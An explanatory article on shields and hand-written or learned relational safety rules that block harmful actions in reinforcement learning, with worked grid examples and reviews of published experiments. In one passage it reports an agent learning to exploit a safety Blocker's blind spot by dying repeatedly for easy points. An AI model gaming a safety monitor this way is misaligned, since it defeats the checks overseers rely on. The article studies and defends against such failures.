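# Safety rules about an agent and surrounding objects that block harmful actions in reinforcement learning

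## What is a safety rule about an agent and the things around it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A safety rule forbids some of those actions. Many safety rules concern the agent's relation to nearby things, such as "if an object is close and directly ahead, do not move forward." A separate program can check every action against these rules before the action takes effect, which matters most while the agent is still learning and its choices are poor. The usual example is a robot that must not run into anything or anyone.

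### Learning by trial and error

A wheeled robot that delivers parcels along city pavements is an example of an agent. At each time step it is in some *state*, which here means its own position and the positions of the people, cars and lamp posts around it. It takes an *action* (forward, left, right or stop), which leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that might be large at the right front door and slightly negative on every step before that. A *policy* maps states to actions, and learning means finding a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The robot therefore has an incentive to hurry,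 but none to avoid pedestrians unless someone provides it.

Many learning methods use *action values*. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate action values from experience and pick the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters to raise the expected return.

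Either way, the agent has to explore, because if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover that another was better. Value-based learners therefore often follow an *epsilon-greedy* policy, which takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Each of the robot's four actions then has a chance of at least ε/4 at every step, however bad it is. With ε = 0.1, that is one in forty, so a robot that is right behind a pedestrian a thousand times will drive into the pedestrian about 25 times through exploration alone. The risk is higher early in training, because experimenters commonly start with ε = 1, which makes every action random, and lower it gradually.

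Learning by trial and error is harmless in a video game but too dangerous on a pavement. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) explain in *Trial without Error* that a *model-free* agent, one that learns without a model of what its actions lead to, will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Training in simulation avoids part of this problem, but people are hard to simulate, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. Copying human demonstrations gives a safer start, though later fine-tuning by trial and error can bring dangerous behaviour back. The danger also continues after the agent stops exploring. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent making the best choices it can on current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

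### Relations, rules and hard constraints

A *relation* is a statement about how the agent stands to an object, true or false in a given state, such as close(robot, x) or ahead(robot, x). A *safety rule* combines relations with an action, and when the whole combination holds, the agent may not take that action. The delivery robot's first rule might be:

close(robot, x) and ahead(robot, x) and action(forward) → forbidden

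The variable x stands for any object, so the same rule covers a van, a child and a kind of obstacle that never came up in training, provided the sensors detect that something is there.

A list of forbidden states would have to cover each case separately. Suppose the robot and five pedestrians share a 10-by-10 grid, with at most one of them in each cell. There are about 7.2 billion possible arrangements, and in roughly 325 million of them a pedestrian stands in the cell directly north of the robot. The list would need an entry for each of those 325 million to stop the robot from moving north into a pedestrian. Adding a sixth pedestrian would require a new list but no change to the rule.

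Another definition of safety forbids any action whose next state is a collision. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) decides against this definition because the agent would need a model that predicts next states, which it does not always have. The relational rule still relies on prediction. Whoever wrote "close and ahead, so not forward" had to predict that moving forward would cause a collision, and the rule is only as good as that prediction. The prediction is easy on a grid where every move covers exactly one cell.

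Designers usually intend such a rule as a *hard constraint*, a condition the agent must meet no matter how much reward it could gain by breaking it. Even if the parcel is urgent and the fastest route runs through a queue at a bus stop, the robot goes round or waits. A preference such as "keep to the left" can be overridden when there is a strong enough reason.

### The check before each action

The component that applies the rules is called a *shield*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions while the agent is running, before they take effect. For the delivery robot, one turn of the loop goes like this.

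The sensors detect a pedestrian 0.6 metres in front and a lamp post four metres to the left. A program turns these measurements into relations. With "close" set at one metre, close(robot, pedestrian) and ahead(robot, pedestrian) are true, and close(robot, lamp post) is false. The learner proposes an action, such as forward. The shield adds action(forward) to the true statements and looks for a rule that they satisfy. The rule above matches when x is the pedestrian, so the shield blocks forward and sends the motors an action that breaks no rule, perhaps stop, which becomes the executed action. If the learner had proposed left, no rule would have matched and the shield would have let the action through. The world then returns a new state and a reward, the learner updates its estimates, and the loop starts again.

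A shield blocks a harmful action before the robot takes it, regardless of what the robot has learned. The designer could instead punish collisions with a *penalty*, a negative reward after an unwanted event. This makes the action less likely in future, but the robot has to hit something before it can learn.

Könighofer and colleagues treat blocking as one of three families of safe reinforcement learning, alongside shaping the reward and giving the learner a second cost function to respect. They see an advantage in blocking because the safety specification does not depend on the agent's goal, so the delivery task can change without changing the rules. They mainly study shields that a computer derives from a formal model of the environment and a specification in a temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A hand-written rule about nearby objects is a simpler way to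 block actions.

### From a "first law" to a human overseer

The idea is older than its use in learning systems. In a story of 1942 Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being, and Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, took it up as an engineering problem. What would such a law look like in logic, and could a program check it cheaply? They worked in classical planning, where a program assembles a sequence of actions in advance and learns nothing. One of their examples is a software robot that receives an order to bring disk use below 90 percent and obeys by deleting irreplaceable files. Their remedy is a constraint of this form:

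dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))

This constraint means that, for every f, the agent must never cause f to be neither on the backup tape nor still a file. The variable f ranges over everything, as x does in the robot's rule. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Deleting a paper would make "is a file" false, which conflicts with the constraint unless a copy is on tape. The planner can archive the paper first, or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If there is no safe way to do so, the agent should refuse the order.

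Weld and Etzioni chose this simple language over two more expressive ones. A utility function, which scores every state of the world, could in the worst case force the agent to examine all plans to find the best. Asking the agent to prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless was computationally intractable. Their constraint, *dont-disturb*, forbids only new violations, so a robot that starts too near a wall has not yet violated it. Robot designers might want to copy this reading, which guarantees that any set of such constraints is mutually consistent. Weld and Etzioni paired dont-disturb, a hard constraint that the agent's goals cannot override, with a weaker instruction, *restore*, which tells the agent to tidy up after itself unless doing so conflicts with its goals.

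Weld and Etzioni had to assume that the agent had complete and correct information about the initial state, that its actions had fully predictable effects, and that nothing except the agent ever changed the world. No real pavement meets all of these conditions. Weld and Etzioni said that how to weaken these assumptions was the most important question they left open.

Learning agents made the problem harder because they have to respect the constraint before they have learned anything. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this requirement, in which a robot on an island must walk to a goal cell. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. Stepping into the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. At every step, the agent also receives its distance from the nearest water cell, which it must keep above zero "even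 during learning". The researchers trained two standard agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, which is value-based, and A2C, which uses policy gradients. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times.

This result is weaker than it may sound because neither algorithm could use the distance signal. Both ignored it, so the experiment measures the accidents caused by unaided trial and error. On that grid, where moves always work as intended, one rule ("if there is water in the next cell on some side, do not move to that side") would have prevented all of those accidents. Unshielded agents still have trouble in newer test worlds. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent on a grid with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. In a second grid, where an adversary pursued the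 agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape.

Also in 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person do the shield's job. The person checked each action an agent proposed in a slowed-down Atari game. If the action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the "Blocker", on these decisions, and it permanently took over from the person. The catastrophes were artificial: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A last-moment correction could avert all of them, and rules about nearby objects are best suited to accidents of this kind.

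Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. A comparison agent that received the penalties but whose actions were never blocked did not get its catastrophe rate down to zero. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, because an agent that avoids the bad action stops seeing examples of it. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of taking the bad action kept drifting, from one in a billion up to 0.3. The catastrophe rate fell when the researchers switched learning off.

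The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50, but did not eliminate them. An agent trained to seek reward can also learn to exploit the Blocker's mistakes when doing so earns more reward, and an earlier version failed badly for this reason. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could repeat a level with easy points by waiting in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The network did not classify that position as dangerous.

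The other difficulty was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong that was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The second number was low because the untrained agent caused catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid most catastrophes would cause one in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days of watching. The scheme still takes far less human time than constant supervision. In a shorter version of the work, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) put full supervision of the Space Invaders run at 125 hours, compared with four hours of labelling.

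When real robots learn, a human operator generally still monitors the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correction, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). Its system gives the last two jobs to a learned intervention agent and keeps the human as a backup. In 2022, Nikonova and colleagues proposed replacing the human entirely with symbolic rules about the agent and nearby objects, which decide when to override the agent. Saunders and colleagues had earlier dismissed hand-coded checks in a footnote, arguing that they do not scale to complex domains where accidents are diverse.

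## How is such a rule written, checked and enforced during training?

A program that replaces a human overseer has to turn the positions of the agent and surrounding objects into relations, compare those relations with the rules, and choose another action when a rule matches. Nikonova and colleagues described a small system that does this in 2022. They wrote rules for five simple games, placed a check between the learner and each game, and recorded scores and deaths. They assumed a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the rule's writer can work out in advance what an action will do.

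### From positions to relations

A sensor or a game supplies coordinates, but a rule needs statements that are true or false. *Qualitative spatial representation*, a branch of artificial intelligence, provides such statements by describing space with a few named relations instead of numbers. *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning* (Cohn and Renz, 2008) defines a relation between two things as a set of pairs. For example, "north" is the set of all pairs (a, b) where b is north of a. Designers usually choose the basic relations so that every pair belongs to exactly one of them. If there were a gap between "north" and "east", a pedestrian in that gap would have no direction, and no rule about directions could apply to them.

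Nikonova and colleagues use cone-shaped directions. Lines run outwards from the agent and divide the plane into wedges, and every object in the wedge around due north counts as north. Frank's *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning about Cardinal Directions* describes versions with four and eight wedges. A program computes the angle from the agent to the object and rounds it to the nearest named direction, which is the nearest multiple of 45 degrees when there are eight. Frank adds a special symbol for two points that are too close together to have a meaningful direction. Renz and Mitra's *Qualitative Direction Calculi with Arbitrary Granularity* (2004) generalised the scheme to any level of detail. The later paper *StarVars* explains that the designer sets this level by choosing how many lines separate the wedges.

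A wedge gets wider with distance. With eight directions, its width is about 0.83 times the distance, so "north" covers a strip 41 centimetres wide at half a metre and more than four metres wide at five metres. A rule that used direction alone would stop the robot for someone on the far side of the street. Adding distance bands such as "near" and "far" solves this. Circles around the agent divide each wedge into pieces, such as "near and north". *On the Robustness of Qualitative Distance- and Direction-Reasoning*, by Hong, Egenhofer and Frank, also studies this combination of distance and direction.

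The number of wedges matters when the robot has width. Suppose a robot is 50 centimetres wide and a thin post stands 50 centimetres north of its centre and 23 centimetres to the east. The post is at an angle of about 25 degrees, which counts as northeast if there are eight directions. A rule that blocks forward movement only for objects to the north would allow the move, and the robot's right side, 25 centimetres from its centre, would hit the post. With four directions, the post counts as north and the rule blocks the move. But that rule would also stop the robot if the post were 45 centimetres to the east, where the robot would have passed it with 20 centimetres to spare. This problem doesn't occur on a grid where the robot and every object each fill exactly one cell.

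Nikonova and colleagues record relations only for objects inside a small region around the agent, which keeps the list short. A follow-up, *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2023), uses a square region divided into 64 parts, each with its own symbol. If nothing is inside the square, the agent receives an empty list and may take any action.

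In these games "north" means towards the top of the screen. A pavement robot turns as it drives, so its rules need "ahead" instead. The program can compute this by subtracting the robot's position from the object's position and then undoing the robot's own rotation:

Δp = R(−φ) · (p_object − p_robot)

Here φ is the robot's heading and R is the matrix that rotates a point by a given angle. The result Δp is the object's position as seen from the robot, and "ahead" is the wedge around the robot's forward direction.

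*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to prepare a learner's input, and its results support describing the world from the agent's position. The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five runs each, and scored them on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. A network given positions relative to the player scored 1.10, while the same network given screen positions scored 0.54. When the researchers shifted the whole picture, the agent using screen positions lost half its score, while the agent using relative positions lost about 1 percent.

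The point of reference matters too. In Tag, a chasing game where objects also have a heading, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to the player, but only 1.4 when they were relative to a fixed landmark. These experiments had no safety rules, but the gain has the same cause. A relational rule can be short because one description applies everywhere on the map, and the agent learns better from relative positions for that reason.

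### The rule and the safety test

In the format that Nikonova and colleagues use, a rule joins one or more relations to a single action. They print the rule against running into something above the agent like this:

close(agent, o) ∧ N(agent, o) ∧ ¬action(up)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and N(agent, o) means that object o is north of the agent. The paper also defines a rule as a combination that "if satisfied would compromise safety". Read literally, the formula and this definition together reverse the rule. The formula is true when a car is to the north and the agent does anything except move up, so the only safe choice would be to drive into the car.

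The intended meaning is clear from their example in the game Freeway, where the action "up" violates the rule if a car is close and north. The 2023 follow-up also explains "Not up" in a list of rules as meaning that the agent cannot perform that action. A consistent version is:

close(agent, o) and north(agent, o) and action(up) → forbidden

The stray "not" doesn't affect the result of the published safety test, because the test puts the same "not" in front of the proposed action before looking for a match.

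Without the extra sign, the test treats an action as safe unless all the relations in some rule against it hold for the same object in the current state. The shield can apply this test to every available action, and the actions that pass form the permitted set.

As an example, take a delivery robot on a grid with the five actions up, down, left, right and stay. "Close" means one cell away, "medium" means two cells away, and the region around the robot extends two cells in each direction. A pedestrian stands in the next cell to the north, a lamp post is in the next cell to the west, and a cyclist is two cells to the east. The program lists six relations:

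- close(robot, pedestrian) and north(robot, pedestrian)
- close(robot, lamp post) and west(robot, lamp post)
- medium(robot, cyclist) and east(robot, cyclist)

There are four rules, one for each direction of movement, and the shield tests each action in turn.

| Proposed action | Relations that would forbid it | Matching object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | close and north | pedestrian | forbidden |
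| left | close and west | lamp post | forbidden |
| right | close and east | none | permitted |
| down | close and south | none | permitted |
| stay | no rule | none | permitted |

The permitted set is {right, down, stay}. Moving right is permitted because the cyclist is east of the robot but not close, and the lamp post is close but not east. A program that checked separately whether any object was close and whether any object was east would block the move unnecessarily. The variable o prevents this mistake because it must stand for the same object throughout the rule.

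In this example, safety also depends on how "close" is defined. Suppose the cyclist is riding west at one cell per step. If the robot moves right, the two enter the same cell at the same moment, although the rules permitted the move. The four rules are correct for stationary objects, but for moving objects "close" has to cover at least the distance that the robot and the object can together travel towards each other in one step. If the rule against moving right also applied at two cells, the permitted set would shrink to {down, stay}, but the robot would also be needlessly blocked from moving towards a lamp post two cells away. A more precise rule would add a relation such as approaching(robot, o), and the program would then need data on the object's motion as well as its position.

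### Rules about something that is missing

All the rules so far forbid an action because an object is present. In Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo, the danger is an absent object. Jumping down is safe if there is a platform below the player, and otherwise the player lands in the water. Nikonova and colleagues therefore check whether there is a platform beneath the agent before they allow the action "down". In the notation above, the rule is:

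no platform p with close(agent, p) and south(agent, p), and action(down) → forbidden

The Frostbite rule does not fit the general format, which lists only relations that hold, because it must state that no object of a certain kind stands in a certain relation to the agent. The program can establish this only if its list of nearby objects is complete. An empty list allows every move in a game about cars but forbids every jump in Frostbite.

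Detection errors also have opposite effects in the two cases. With cars, the dangerous error is overlooking one, because the agent may drive into it; a false report only makes the agent wait for no reason. With platforms, the dangerous error is reporting one that is not there, because the agent then falls into the water; overlooking a real platform only loses a chance to jump. A pavement robot needs both kinds of rule, since it must not drive into a pedestrian or over the edge of a staircase. Its designers would want it to report a pedestrian on slight evidence but solid ground only on strong evidence.

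The other games needed further variations. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player must avoid ghosts but can eat them for extra points at certain times, so the rule needs an exception. In Space Invaders, the player has to dodge bullets. The rule format can only forbid actions, so a designer can't directly write "move when a bullet is close", but can get the same effect by forbidding every action that leaves the player in place while a bullet is close overhead.

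### Two versions of safe epsilon-greedy

Nikonova and colleagues put the safety test into the epsilon-greedy policy, call the result *safe epsilon-greedy* and offer it in two versions. The first, *guided exploration*, checks only the random actions:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is below ε, work out the permitted set and pick one of its actions at random.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest estimated value, with no check.

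The second version, *full guidance*, begins in the same way but also checks the learner's own choice:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If it is below ε, pick an action at random from the permitted set.
3. Otherwise, find the action with the highest estimated value and test it against the rules.
4. If no rule forbids it, take it. If a rule does, pick an action at random from the permitted set instead.

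In both versions, if the permitted set is empty, the program picks at random from all actions, including forbidden ones. The rules are therefore a hard constraint only when they permit at least one action. In the grid example they always do, because no rule forbids staying.

The difference between the versions is easiest to see in the same grid state. Suppose the parcel's destination lies to the north, so the learner gives "up" the highest value although the pedestrian is in the way. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities of the executed action are:

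| Executed action | Ordinary epsilon-greedy | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| up (into the pedestrian) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 |
| left (into the lamp post) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| down | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| stay | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

Guided exploration hardly helps in this state because the danger comes from the action the learner rates highest, which guided exploration does not check. It helps most at the start of training, when ε is commonly 1 and it behaves identically to full guidance. As ε falls, it checks fewer actions, and at ε = 0.1 it checks one in ten. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way could still act unsafely in a state it has never met, and they give this as the reason for full guidance.

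Full guidance prevents the collision, but once a rule blocks "up", the program picks one of the other three actions at random, even if the agent has learned a good estimate of which is best. If going right is the quickest way round the pedestrian, the robot does so only a third of the time. A shield could instead take the permitted action with the highest estimated value, which would be just as safe under the rules and would usually make faster progress.

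After either version chooses an action, the learner stores the executed action in its memory and trains on it. Nikonova and colleagues expect the method to work with any *off-policy* algorithm that explores in this way. An off-policy algorithm can estimate the value of the best policy from actions that a different procedure chose, so it can still learn when a shield changes some of them.

### Scores and deaths in five games

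The first test was Crossroad, a grid game designed by the researchers in which the agent must cross a road with seven cars moving left or right. The agent has the same five actions as the robot in the example above. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the other side and −1 for a collision, which ends the game. The other four tests were the Atari games Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. In Freeway, the player also crosses a road but can only move up, move down or wait, and a collision does not end the game. The player scores a point for each crossing until time runs out.

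In all five games, the learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. It draws remembered steps at random and, for each one, adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An older copy of the network supplies the values of Q(s′, a′), which makes training more stable. The researchers compared an agent without rules, one with guided exploration and one with full guidance. All three had the same network and the same settings, and they differed only in how they chose actions during training. In Crossroad, the researchers repeated the comparison with tabular Q-learning, which keeps its estimates in a table, to see the effect of the rules without the instability of neural networks.

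Training lasted 25,000 episodes, or fewer than 20 million frames. The table below gives the maximum rewards during training. It also includes results that Nikonova and colleagues took from earlier work for a random agent, a human player, and a DQN trained on screen images for 50 million frames.

| Agent | Crossroad | Freeway | Frostbite | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN without rules | −0.8 | 27.3 | 358.0 | 2780.0 | 1155.0 |
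| DQN, guided exploration | 1.0 | 28.9 | 490.0 | 3558.0 | 1470.0 |
| DQN, full guidance | 1.0 | 30.5 | 470.0 | 3820.0 | 1670.0 |
| Random agent | −1.0 | 0 | 65.2 | 307.3 | 148.0 |
| Human player | 1.0 | 29.6 | 4334.7 | 6951.6 | 1668.7 |
| DQN from images | not given | 30.3 | 328.3 | 2311.0 | 1449.7 |

Both sets of rules raised the maximum in every game. Full guidance raised it by 12 percent in Freeway, 31 percent in Frostbite, 37 percent in Ms. Pac-Man and 45 percent in Space Invaders. The largest difference was in Crossroad, where the agent without rules had not learned to cross after 25,000 episodes, while both agents with rules reached the highest possible score.

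Nikonova and colleagues report "superhuman or state-of-the-art performance", but their figures support this in only some games. The agent with full guidance beat the human player in Freeway, and their scores in Space Invaders differed by 1.3 points out of more than 1,600. In Ms. Pac-Man it reached 55 percent of the human score. In Frostbite the best agent scored 490 and the human nearly nine times as much. Staying out of the water keeps the player alive, but the player also has to build the igloo, and no safety rule covers how to do that.

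Maximum rewards are a weak basis for comparing agents. The figures of −0.8 and 27.3 must be averages over several episodes, since one game of Crossroad gives −1, 0 or 1 and one game of Freeway gives a whole number of points. Each maximum is therefore the highest average an agent reached. A few lucky episodes can set that figure, which favours agents whose scores vary widely. The table also doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

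Derstroff and colleagues report an uncertainty range for each score. The range was 1.04 to 1.16 for their agent with relative positions and 0.51 to 0.58 for the one with screen positions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Without such ranges for Frostbite, we can't judge whether guided exploration, which scored 490, is better than full guidance, which scored 470. The claim that rules help at all is better supported, because scores improved in all five games with both versions.

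Nikonova and colleagues' plots of average reward over time also show that the agents with rules started out ahead. In Crossroad, both agents with rules did better in their first episode than the agent without rules ever did. An agent has learned almost nothing by then, so this early advantage must come from the knowledge that people put into the rules. In every game, the agents with rules also needed fewer episodes to match the best score of the agent without them. The researchers attribute this to a smaller search space, since an agent that never tries forbidden actions has less to explore. In Crossroad, an agent penalized for collisions but given no rules did not outperform the agents with rules.

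Deaths and collisions during training fell in every game, but never to zero. They fell less in some games than in others, which Nikonova and colleagues attribute to the rules' one-step look-ahead. It cannot keep Ms. Pac-Man out of a corridor where ghosts will trap her several moves later. The way they counted deaths may also be part of the reason. They report the number of deaths relative to the agent without rules, but in a game with a fixed number of lives, a player who continues to the end loses all of them however well they play. A careful agent and a reckless one would therefore have nearly equal counts over the same number of complete games. Deaths per frame, which Saunders and colleagues used for Road Runner, would show the difference between the two agents more clearly.

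The shield also checked every action while the full-guidance agent was being scored, so the scores measure the network and the shield together. The network alone might do worse.

### What people had to supply

The experiments relied on exact object positions, which an Atari 2600 stores in its 128 bytes of working memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated versions of the games' code to find the right bytes for 22 games, and they released a tool that reads them at every step. The tool supplies ten coordinates of objects other than the player for Freeway, nine for Frostbite and ten for Ms. Pac-Man. The shield that Nikonova and colleagues built used this tool to find nearby objects, so it did not have to recognise them in an image.

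Even this source has gaps. For Space Invaders, the tool of Anand and colleagues provides only one coordinate for small objects such as missiles. That gives a missile's height or its horizontal position, but a rule about dodging needs both. Whoever writes the rule has to find the missing coordinate elsewhere in memory or settle for a cruder rule, such as moving whenever any missile is low on the screen.

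Nikonova and colleagues say that an image processor could easily replace the tool. That may be true for an Atari screen, where each kind of object looks much the same every time. On a pavement, the shield would depend on cameras and other sensors that sometimes miss objects, and none of these experiments measured how many violations those misses would cause. In 2026 Derstroff and colleagues still read object positions from game memory, and they list imperfect detection among the questions for future research.

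The choice of games also favours the method. Nikonova and colleagues picked games in which an agent has to play safely to do well, and they suggest that this is one reason the scores rose. In Crossroad, a collision ends the game with a negative reward, so a rule that prevents collisions would almost certainly help. The results would be worse in a game that rewards risk. In Road Runner, for example, Saunders and colleagues' agent gained points by dying, so a rule that kept it alive would have lowered its score. Nikonova and colleagues accept that the highest score may sometimes require an unsafe action, and say that they put safety first. Their experiments do not measure how much reward an agent gives up when safety and score conflict.

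People wrote all the rules for the main experiments by hand, using their knowledge of how each game works. This takes little effort for simple grid games. For example, the 2023 follow-up includes FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses ice with holes in it. The game needs only four rules, one for each direction.

The relations also take work to define, because the same word can need a different definition in each game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "left of" in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player usefully counts as left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, "left of" depends on the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. Earlier systems of this kind relied on experts to program each definition separately.

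"Close" and "north" can mislead in the same way. An enemy on the platform above may be close to the player and north of them but unable to reach them. Similarly, a pedestrian behind a railing may be close to a robot and directly ahead of it, but not in its path if the robot is about to turn. Nikonova and colleagues call writing rules by hand "cumbersome and time-consuming", and they added a short experiment in which a program learned a rule for Crossroad from examples.

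## Who writes the rules, and can they be learned?

Four rules are enough for a robot on a grid, but on a real pavement it would also need rules for kerbs, dogs, glass doors and much else, and someone would have to revise them whenever the route changed. Nikonova and colleagues accept that rules become harder to write in complex domains and suggest that the agent could learn them instead. Other researchers have tried to get rules from experts' labels, ordinary sentences and language models.

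### A classifier in place of a rule

In the short experiment on Crossroad, Nikonova and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to sort game states, described by their relations, into safe and unsafe. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of an example and turns the total into a probability. Before the agent acted, a model of the game predicted the next state, and the classifier labeled that state safe or unsafe. A tabular Q-learning agent that combined this check with guided exploration had almost the same learning curve as agents with hand-written rules.

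The classifier's task was simpler than writing rules by hand, because the model had already predicted the action's outcome and the classifier only had to recognise whether that state was dangerous. The researchers had chosen relational rules partly to avoid needing such a model. They tested the classifier in a single game and left larger experiments to later work.

### Rules from the agent's own deaths

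Their 2023 follow-up needs no such model. Its rule-driven deep Q-learning agent, RDQ, is a DQN that finds its own rules while it plays. Nikonova and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Whenever an action leads to immediate death, store the action and the relations that held just before it.
2. After a fixed number of steps, drop every stored pair that has occurred fewer than 10 times.
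3. Pass the remaining pairs to Popper, a program by Cropper and Morel that looks for rules to explain them.
4. Use these rules for full guidance.
5. Stop updating the rules once the reward for an episode passes a set threshold. If the reward later falls too low, assume that the world has changed, clear the stored pairs and start again.

Popper is a system for *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules to explain a set of examples. Suppose the delivery robot on its grid has had four experiences, where "close" again means one cell away:

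| Nearby objects | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian one cell north | up | collision |
| lamp post one cell north | up | collision |
| bin two cells north, lamp post one cell east | up | no collision |
| pedestrian one cell north | right | no collision |

The program needs a rule that covers both collisions and neither of the safe moves. "Never move up" also forbids the third move. So does "never move up when something is close", because of the lamp post, and "never move up when something is north", because of the bin. A rule that forbids every action when something is close and north rules out the fourth move, and a rule about pedestrians alone misses the second collision. The shortest rule that fits is the one a person would have written:

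close(robot, x) and north(robot, x) and action(up) → forbidden

Popper uses failed candidate rules to shorten the search. If a rule wrongly covers a safe move, every more general rule will cover it too, so the program skips those. If a rule misses a collision, the program skips the more specific versions. The user supplies background knowledge and a *bias*, which limits the form the rules can take.

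Without the two safe moves in this example, "never move up" would explain both collisions and would be shorter than the correct rule. Nikonova and colleagues describe giving Popper only the fatal pairs and mention no safe moves as counterexamples. The learned rules they print for Crossroad include directions, so the bias probably kept the rules from becoming too broad.

Dropping rare pairs prevents a freak event from becoming a rule, but it also requires the agent to die repeatedly. The agent can learn each of FrozenLake's four rules only from deaths that followed a move in one particular direction, so it must fall through the ice at least 40 times to learn all four. If the world changes enough to trigger step 5, the agent has to start dying repeatedly again. A robot cannot learn to avoid pedestrians this way on a real street. Its designers would have to simulate the collisions or count near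 misses as collisions.

### A teacher built from the rules

RDQ also trains its network to avoid forbidden actions, so that it depends less on the shield. At each training step, the program takes the probabilities π′ that the older copy of the network gives to the actions. It sets the forbidden ones to zero and shares the freed probability equally among the permitted ones. The result is the *teacher policy*:

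π_teacher(a | s) = π′(a | s) + p_bad / |A_safe| if a is permitted, and 0 if a is forbidden

Here p_bad is the total probability of the forbidden actions and |A_safe| is the number of permitted actions. The formula that Nikonova and colleagues print divides by the number of forbidden actions instead. This must be a mistake, because their text says that the "good" actions share the probability. The difference shows up in the earlier grid state, where a pedestrian to the north and a lamp post to the west rule out "up" and "left":

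| Action | Network | Teacher, dividing by 3 permitted actions | Teacher as printed, dividing by 2 forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| down | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| stay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

Probabilities have to add up to 1, and the printed version guarantees this only when there are as many forbidden actions as permitted ones.

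The training loss then has two parts:

L = L_Q + λ · D_KL(π_student, π_teacher)

L_Q is the usual DQN loss, the squared error in the action values. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The weight λ sets how strongly the teacher influences the student network.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. D_KL(P, Q) is usually defined as the sum of P(a) · log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all actions. With the student first, "up" contributes 0.5 · log(0.5/0), which is infinite. With the teacher first, the divergence in this example is about 0.94, and it shrinks as the student moves probability from "up" and "left" to the other actions. The program presumably uses the teacher-first order or replaces each zero with a tiny number.

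### Tests in changed worlds

Nikonova and colleagues tested whether RDQ could adapt when a game changed after initial training. They compared it with an ordinary DQN and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. All the agents trained first on the standard version of a game and then on altered levels.

In Crossroad, the researchers used nine settings for the cars' speeds and directions, including the original, and generated 100 levels with random noise for each. RDQ's performance dropped only slightly across these 900 levels and quickly recovered. The performance of DQN and PPO dropped sharply in most settings and did not recover within 1,000 episodes. RDQ also did better than both on 200 FrozenLake levels, half with shuffled holes and half with flipped start and goal positions.

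In Super Mario Bros., which was harder, the agents learned level 1-1 and then moved to levels 1-2, 1-3 and 1-4. RDQ showed little resilience, though it still learned every level faster than the other two agents. The researchers attribute the drop to how different the levels look, since the network received images in this game but object positions in the other two games. A rule against walking into an enemy may hold on every level, but the network still has to learn how to get through each new one.

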